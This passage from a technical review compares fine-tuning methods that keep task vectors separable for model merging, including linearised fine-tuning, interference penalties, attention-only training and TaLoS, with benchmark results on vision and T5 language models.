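Sequential fine-tuning, which trains one network on tasks in turn, tests confinement from a starting point that earlier training has changed. Let τ2′ be the change from training on task 2 starting at θ0 + τ1. Forgetting of task 1 reflects how much τ2′, applied at full strength, disturbs the network's outputs on task 1. Training on task 2 from θ0 might have caused some of the same disturbance, so forgetting alone does not show that training on task 1 damaged the starting point. The kernel analysis by Doan and colleagues, described earlier, cannot separate that disturbance from damage caused by training on task 1 either, because it assumes that the gradients stay fixed during training.

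Some indirect evidence suggests that fine-tuned networks can still take further useful updates. Zhou and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers that alternated short fine-tuning with merging, using each merged network as the starting point for the next round of specialists. With the total amount of fine-tuning fixed, merging more often improved accuracy across the tasks, so the first round of updates did not prevent later rounds from combining. But each merged network had already learned something about all the tasks, which differs from specialising in one task and then adding unrelated ones.

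Further training on all the tasks together may not fully undo the effects of fine-tuning specialists for too long. In another experiment, *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* placed LoRA specialists in a network with a router, which decides which specialist processes each part of the input, and then continued training on all the tasks together. In the time allowed, networks built from specialists that had trained for too long ended with about 2% lower accuracy than those built from specialists with less training.

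These results concern final accuracy, and none of the experiments mapped the disentanglement error around a fine-tuned network. A direct test would fine-tune a network on one task, train separate copies of it on two new tasks, and measure how much the two new updates interfere. Repeating the measurement with updates of the same length, trained from θ0 on the same two tasks, would show whether the first round of fine-tuning made tasks harder to separate.

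## Fine-tuning methods that keep tasks separate

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on one task, but that loss does not constrain the network's outputs on other tasks' inputs. Several modified procedures are designed to produce task vectors that interfere less. Most build on the condition, derived earlier for the linear regime, that a task vector's product with the gradients at other tasks' inputs should be zero. Some penalise that product during training, and others train only weights that should keep it small. The oldest procedure instead forces the network into the linear regime.

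### Linearised fine-tuning

Post-hoc linearisation puts a finished task vector into the linearised model f_lin. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues instead trained f_lin itself in 2023, adjusting τ to minimise the average of

L( f(x; θ0) + τ · ∇f(x; θ0), y )

where L is the usual classification loss and y the correct label. The data, learning rate and number of steps stay the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the method needs nothing from other tasks.

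The gradient has an entry for every weight and every class score, but training needs only its product with τ, called a Jacobian-vector product. A single pass through the network can compute it. Each layer passes on its usual value h together with ḣ, the rate at which h changes as the weights move along τ. A linear layer with pre-trained weights W0 and update ΔW computes

z = W0h and ż = W0ḣ + ΔWh

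and a non-linear function φ turns this pair into φ(z) and φ′(z)ż. Adding the two final results gives the output of f_lin. In an ordinary network, ΔW would also multiply the change in h. That extra term makes updates in successive layers multiply, as in the toy network a·b·x, and linearisation removes it.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimate that inference with a linearised model takes two to three times as long and that training needs twice the memory. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* reports somewhat smaller increases. A training step took 1.9 times as long and used 57% more memory on ViT-B/32, and took 1.3 times as long and used 15% more memory on ViT-L/14. Some of the overhead remains after training, because the merged model must also run in linearised form and store θ0 alongside the combined task vector.

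The results on the eight benchmark tasks, in percent, are as follows.

| | ViT-B/32, ordinary | ViT-B/32, linearised | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, linearised | ViT-L/14, ordinary | ViT-L/14, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: accuracy | 71.4 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.5 |
| Addition: normalised accuracy | 76.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 93.5 |
| Negation: target accuracy | 24.0 | 10.9 | 19.2 | 11.3 | 18.0 | 7.9 |
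| Negation: ImageNet accuracy | 60.7 | 60.8 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

Weak specialists cannot explain this rise in normalised accuracy. On ViT-B/32, the linearised specialists average about 90% accuracy and the ordinary ones about 93%. Merging keeps roughly 68% of the linearised specialists' improvement over the pre-trained network and 51% of the ordinary specialists' improvement.

For negation, linearity may matter more than training the task vector for f_lin. On ViT-B/16, post-hoc linearisation of ordinary task vectors lowered target accuracy to 10.8%, slightly below the 11.3% in the table for vectors trained for f_lin.

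Linearised fine-tuning also helped the CLIP-trained ConvNeXt, raising its merged accuracy from 79.1% to 81.1%. It failed on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, which needed a new classification layer for each task. Merged accuracy fell from 54.9% to 41.8%, although normalised accuracy rose from 52.2% to 66.1%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to poor single-task performance, and the figures imply that the linearised specialists averaged only about 63%. One possible reason is that the network had to learn a new layer and adapt its features to that layer at the same time. The interaction between those two changes is a product term, which linearisation removes.

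The reported rise in normalised accuracy is doubtful, because the figure for ordinary fine-tuning is impossibly low. Normalised accuracy is a network's accuracy divided by a specialist's, which is at most 100%, so a network with 54.9% accuracy must have a normalised accuracy of at least 54.9%. If the ordinary specialists averaged 90%, the network's normalised accuracy would be about 61%, and the advantage of linearisation would shrink from 14 points to 5.

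### Penalising interference

Linearisation alone does not remove interference, so Yoshida and colleagues add the product of the task vector and the other tasks' gradients to the loss for linearised fine-tuning:

L( f_lin(x; θ0 + τ), y ) + λ Σt ‖τ · ∇f(xt; θ0)‖²

The sum runs over the other tasks, xt is an input from task t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs images from the other tasks but not their labels.

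Computing the penalty for every other task takes 2.03 seconds per step on ViT-B/32, compared with 0.36 for plain linearised fine-tuning. Yoshida and colleagues therefore penalise one other task per step, in rotation, using an eighth as many images as the main loss. This reduces the time per step to 0.37 seconds and lowers merged accuracy only from 86.4% to 84.5%. They used this faster version in their main experiments, which give the following accuracies, in percent, after adding all eight task vectors.

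| | ViT-B/32, α = 1 | ViT-B/32, best α | ViT-L/14, α = 1 | ViT-L/14, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.9 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 84.0 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 55.4 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 85.8 |
| Linearised with the penalty | 84.2 | 84.5 | 90.8 | 90.8 |

The penalised vectors work almost equally well at α = 1 and at the best coefficient. This is good evidence of separation, since α = 1 is the best choice for linearised vectors that do not interfere. The penalised vectors also come within about three points of joint training on labelled data from all eight tasks, which reached 87.8% on ViT-B/32 and 92.6% on ViT-L/14.

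Yoshida and colleagues also give τJp, the average size of the squared term in the penalty, for every pair of tasks and for each task with itself. On ViT-B/32, plain linearised vectors have an average τJp of 11.6 on their own task and 6.8 between tasks. The penalty lowers these averages to 8.8 and 1.2, reductions of 24% and 83%. Single-task accuracy hardly changed, so it didn't depend on the part of the own-task effect that was lost. The largest remaining value between tasks is 2.3, for traffic signs and house numbers.

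The penalty also helps when future tasks are unknown. In one experiment, it covered only each vector's effect on earlier tasks in a sequence, leaving out the effect of earlier vectors on later tasks, which is half of the possible interference. Merged accuracy on ViT-B/32 was still 83.6%. The penalty can also repair existing linearised vectors. For EuroSAT and SVHN, which interfere severely, 100 further steps with the penalty raised normalised accuracy above 99%.

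The disentanglement error does not cover inputs from outside the merged tasks. In another experiment, Yoshida and colleagues tested such inputs by merging vectors for six tasks in ViT-B/32 and measuring the network's accuracy on the two tasks they had left out. With perfect disentanglement, accuracy on these two would stay at its pre-trained level.

| | Six merged tasks (%) | SVHN (%) | RESISC45 (%) |
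|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network | 48.8 | 31.6 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.4 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 77.4 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Linearised with the penalty | 85.4 | 42.4 | 54.3 |

On RESISC45, plain linearised fine-tuning reduced accuracy more than ordinary fine-tuning did, so its advantage on the merged tasks did not extend to these aerial scenes. The penalised network lost the least accuracy but still fell six points below the pre-trained one. On SVHN, ordinary fine-tuning helped most, probably because training on handwritten digits also helps with house numbers. Yoshida and colleagues accept the loss of such useful transfer as a consequence of disentanglement.

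In negation, the penalty lowered average target accuracy on ViT-B/32 to 6.7%, compared with 11.8% for linearised and 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same study. But the tasks protected by the penalty included ImageNet, the control task, so this method, unlike the other fine-tuning methods, was trained to preserve the outputs on which it was later tested.

### Replacing the other tasks' images

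Developers may be unable to share their training images for reasons of privacy or storage. Porrello and colleagues replace the images in the penalty with a summary of the network's gradients. Averaging the squared change that a vector τ makes over the images of task t gives

τᵀGtτ, where Gt is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

and J(x) contains the gradients of all the outputs at x. Whoever holds the images can compute Gt once, without labels, and share it in their place.

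The full matrix is too large to store. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its part of Gt has 5.6 trillion entries. Porrello and colleagues use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), a technique from optimisation research that treats each layer separately and stores two small matrices for it, A and B. A averages the products of the layer's inputs with one another, and B does the same for the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the layer's outputs. For this layer, the two matrices have about 10 million entries in total.

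Suppose an update responds to one input pattern v and changes one combination of output features u, so that ΔW = uvᵀ. Its penalty is then

(uᵀBu)(vᵀAv)

The first factor measures how strongly the network's outputs on the other task's images depend on u, and the second measures how strongly those images produce the pattern v. The penalty is small if either factor is small, which happens when the update changes features the other task does not use or responds to patterns that are rare in that task's images.

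KFAC replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, so it can misestimate interference between tasks. Suppose half of the other task's images contain the pattern v but do not depend on u, while the rest depend on u but lack v. The update affects none of them, yet KFAC penalises it because both averages are positive. If instead half of the images both contain v and depend on u, and the rest do neither, KFAC underestimates the interference by a factor of two. KFAC also treats layers separately, so it ignores how changes in different layers can cancel or reinforce one another.

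The loss adds the penalties for all the other tasks, each weighted by the size of its dataset. Storing separate matrices for each task would make memory and computing time grow with the number of tasks, so Porrello and colleagues merge them into a single set, which adds further approximation. They report better results than earlier methods in task addition and negation, with little sensitivity to the scaling coefficient. The method is "dataless" only for the person doing the fine-tuning, because for every other task, someone with access to its images must first compute the matrices.

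### Training only the attention weights

Another way to limit interference is to freeze most of the network. In a transformer, attention modules move information between image patches or words, and feed-forward modules then process each position separately. Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, train only the four weight matrices in each attention module and freeze everything else, including the biases. Training uses the task's ordinary loss and no data from other tasks. The merged network runs without the extra computation that linearisation requires.

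On ViT-B/32, attention-only fine-tuning gave a merged accuracy of 78.4%, compared with 70.0% for ordinary and 76.3% for linearised fine-tuning in the same study. On ViT-L/14, the figures were 87.9%, 84.4% and 85.5%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the linearity of attention modules. Post-hoc linearisation changed single-task accuracy less after attention-only fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. They infer that the task vectors are disentangled, but near-linearity alone does not ensure disentanglement.

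Their own comparison of different sets of trainable weights also suggests that attention is only a small part of the explanation. All figures are percentages for ViT-B/32.

| Weights trained | Specialists | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 89.6 | 78.4 |
| Attention weights and biases | 89.5 | 77.7 |
| Attention and feed-forward weights | 89.0 | 76.5 |
| Attention and feed-forward weights and biases | 89.4 | 77.8 |

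Training the feed-forward modules as well lowered scores by 0 to 2 points, yet all four versions beat ordinary fine-tuning by at least 6.5 points. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something the four versions share. A possible cause is that they all freeze parts, such as the patch embedding and the normalisation weights, that ordinary fine-tuning changes. Testing this would require freezing only those parts.

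Jin and colleagues also argue that the classification layer limits task arithmetic, because their heatmaps show less disentanglement error in the image features than in the final predictions. However, they measured error in the features with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a continuous distance between distributions, and error in the predictions by counting changed labels. These scales are not comparable, so the lower error in the features doesn't show that the classification layer causes the interference.

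### Training the least sensitive weights

*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* chooses the weights by measurement. Its method, TaLoS, trains the weights that have the least influence on the pre-trained network's output. The sensitivity of weight j is the average of

( ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θj )²

over the task's images, with each label y drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. TaLoS computes these scores on a few batches of images, freezes some of the most sensitive weights and repeats the process, typically for four rounds. Ordinary fine-tuning then changes only the 1% to 10% of weights that remain.

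The interference τ · ∇f(x; θ0) is a sum over weights, so it should be small if the weights that move have small gradients on every task. TaLoS has no access to other tasks' images, so it relies on the same weights being insensitive on every task. To check this, the researchers used one task's images to find the least sensitive 10% of weights, set those weights to zero, and tested the model on the other tasks. ViT-L/14 kept between 94% and 105% of its original accuracy on every task. In ViT-B/32, however, zeroing some selections of weights cut accuracy on traffic signs by about 15% and raised it on house numbers by up to 18%, so these weights do affect the output.

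A network can learn a task through weights that each barely matter, because training can align many small effects. If each of k weights can change a score by ε, training can make their effects add up to kε. On another task, where the signs of the effects are unrelated, they would typically add up to only √k · ε. AdamW also helps, because it lets weights with small gradients move about as far as others.

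In the same study, TaLoS had a merged accuracy of 79.7% on ViT-B/32, compared with 76.7% for linearised fine-tuning and 71.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. On ViT-L/14, TaLoS scored 88.4%, linearised fine-tuning 88.3% and ordinary fine-tuning 86.1%. TaLoS's negation results were within half a point of linearised fine-tuning's on all three encoders.

Fine-tuning on a single task with TaLoS also reduced accuracy on other tasks less than ordinary fine-tuning did. After ordinary fine-tuning on EuroSAT, ViT-B/32 kept 55% of its original accuracy on RESISC45, compared with 99% after TaLoS. However, digit tasks remained entangled. Training on MNIST with TaLoS cut accuracy on SVHN by 40%, and training on traffic signs raised it by 73%.

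LoTA, a competing method, trains the weights that matter most to the task. Its merged accuracy on ViT-B/32 was only 64.9%, and the model it fine-tuned on EuroSAT kept 1% of the original accuracy on Cars. These results support the case for training insensitive weights, but LoTA outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the two larger encoders, so the choice of weights cannot fully explain performance.

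TaLoS used far less time and memory than the other methods in these experiments. On ViT-L/14, selecting the weights and training them took 719 seconds on average, compared with 2,480 for ordinary fine-tuning and 3,312 for linearised fine-tuning. Peak memory was 7.8 GiB, compared with 18.6 and 21.3. TaLoS saves time and memory because, in the vision transformers, it selects almost only the query and key projections, the parts of each attention module that determine which image patches influence one another, so training can skip many of the other gradients.

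### Orthogonal columns

OrthoReg, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026, adds a penalty that pushes the columns of each layer's update ΔW to be orthogonal to one another. The penalty depends only on the weights, so it requires no images from other tasks. They motivate it with their theory that different tasks use different features, but the penalty's connection to the interference condition is indirect. An update that changes only one column satisfies orthogonality trivially, and that column can still respond strongly to another task's images.

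Orthogonality does limit how much an update can change a layer's features all at once. Suppose ΔW has n non-zero columns, each of length ℓ, and the layer's input is h. The squared changes in the n features add up to at most

ℓ²‖h‖² if the columns are orthogonal

nℓ²‖h‖² if they are parallel

If an update's columns are parallel, a single input pattern can strongly change every feature. Orthogonal columns prevent this, but they limit changes on the update's own task just as much, so OrthoReg may reduce interference partly by restraining learning. This fits the earlier estimate that OrthoReg made the ViT-L/14 specialists about six points less accurate.

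### Learning a task well and keeping it separate

The table below shows results, in percent, for ViT-L/14 on the eight benchmark tasks. It includes every method except the one by Porrello and colleagues. Each row compares a method with ordinary fine-tuning in the same study. The specialists' accuracies are estimates, calculated by dividing merged accuracy by normalised accuracy.

| Method | Merged, ordinary | Merged, with method | Specialists, ordinary | Specialists, with method |
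|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised fine-tuning | 85.1 | 88.5 | 96 | 95 |
| Attention only | 84.4 | 87.9 | 94 | 94 |
| τJp penalty | 84.0 | 90.8 | 94 | 92 |
| TaLoS | 86.1 | 88.4 | 96 | 93 |
| OrthoReg | 84.1 | 88.2 | 94 | 88 |

The merged accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning varies by about two points between studies, so small differences between the methods mean little. The gain from linearised fine-tuning also varies, from 3.4 points in the original study to 1.8 in Yoshida and colleagues' experiments and 1.1 in Jin and colleagues'.

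The τJp penalty has the clearest lead and is the only method in the table that uses other tasks' images. AdaMerging leaves fine-tuning unchanged and instead uses unlabelled images from the tasks to learn the merging coefficients. It also reached 90.8% on ViT-L/14, according to figures that Yoshida and colleagues took from its original paper. On ViT-B/32 the penalty was better, with 84.5% against 80.1%. For a large encoder, then, changing fine-tuning may offer little advantage over choosing better coefficients afterwards.

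Most of the methods produce models that are slightly worse at their own task, so ordinary fine-tuning is probably better for someone who needs only one task. Keeping tasks separate does not always reduce performance, however. In a linearised model with one gradient direction per task, a task vector can change task 2's output by any amount without affecting task 1, unless the two directions are parallel. If the angle between them is φ, the shortest vector that does this is 1/sin φ times as long as the shortest one that makes the same change to task 2 but may also affect task 1. It is less than 2% longer at 80° and nearly six times as long at 10°.

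Longer updates are more likely to leave the linear regime, and outside it the condition at θ0 no longer prevents interference. Yoshida and colleagues avoid this problem by running the merged model in linearised form. TaLoS does not, so it relies on fine-tuning staying close to linear. The gradients of ViT-B/32 barely changed during TaLoS training, but post-hoc linearisation matched the fine-tuned network less well on traffic signs, MNIST and SVHN than on the other tasks.

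With TaLoS, freezing a larger share of the weights improved the merged model's accuracy but slightly reduced single-task accuracy, until about 90% of the weights were frozen. Beyond that point both declined, because too few trainable weights remained to learn the task.

### Tests on language models

The methods vary in how well they transfer to text. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* compares three of them on seven text tasks, such as answering questions and choosing a story's ending. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, after task addition.

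| | T5-Small | T5-Base | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network | 55.7 | 53.5 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.0 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 64.1 | 74.7 | 69.4 |
| TaLoS | 65.0 | 75.9 | 79.1 |

On T5-Large, combining task vectors from linearised fine-tuning gave accuracy six points lower than combining those from ordinary fine-tuning. The single-task models seem to average about 88% with either method, so weaker single-task models do not explain the gap. Normalised accuracy was also lower with linearised fine-tuning, at 79.0% compared with 85.3%, so its vectors combined less well. The advantage that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found in CLIP therefore does not hold for every pre-trained network, even when linearised training works well on single tasks.

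TaLoS raised absolute accuracy by almost four points on T5-Large but did not improve it on T5-Small. T5-Small's normalised accuracy rose from 88.0% to 97.2% only because the specialists it is measured against became less accurate.

The negation results for T5 are harder to interpret. Subtracting a vector lowered average target accuracy on T5-Large to 41.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% with TaLoS. Most of these tasks offer only two answers, so guessing would score about 45% on average. Both results are below that, which makes them weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that language tasks are harder to remove than image tasks. The control task also offers two answers, and the pre-trained network scored only 45.7% on it. Because the network was no better than chance to begin with, the control could hardly reveal any damage.

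Yoshida and colleagues tested their penalty on T5-Small with four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Average accuracy after merging was 82.7%, compared with 74.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.0% for linearised fine-tuning. About 90% of the improvement over linearised fine-tuning came from one task, judging film reviews, where accuracy rose from 57.6% to 92.5%. The penalty therefore fixed severe interference on that task but did little for the other three.

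Jin and colleagues merged seven GLUE tasks in Flan-T5-base, a version of T5 that had already learned to follow instructions on many tasks. Accuracy averaged 73.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 77.8% with linearised fine-tuning and 85.3% with attention-only fine-tuning. Training took about 18, 41 and 10 minutes respectively. The comparison omits Flan-T5's accuracy before this fine-tuning. Its earlier training may have taught it much of what these tasks require, in which case a method could score well partly by changing the network less.

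Yoshida and colleagues also repeated the experiment on removing toxic language with GPT-2 Small. The share of toxic passages fell from 1.3% to 0.4% with the penalty and to 0.9% with plain linearised fine-tuning. With a thousand passages per model, that is 13, 4 and 9 passages, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

The results at full strength are more convincing. Subtracting the whole vector raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 29.4 to 95.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 66.7 with linearised fine-tuning, but only to 30.7 with the penalty. This is the only one of these language experiments in which the network generates free text. The T5 networks choose from a fixed list of answers, and the largest has fewer than a billion parameters. Yoshida and colleagues leave tests on larger language models to future work, and suggest linearising only small added matrices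 to keep the computational demands manageable.
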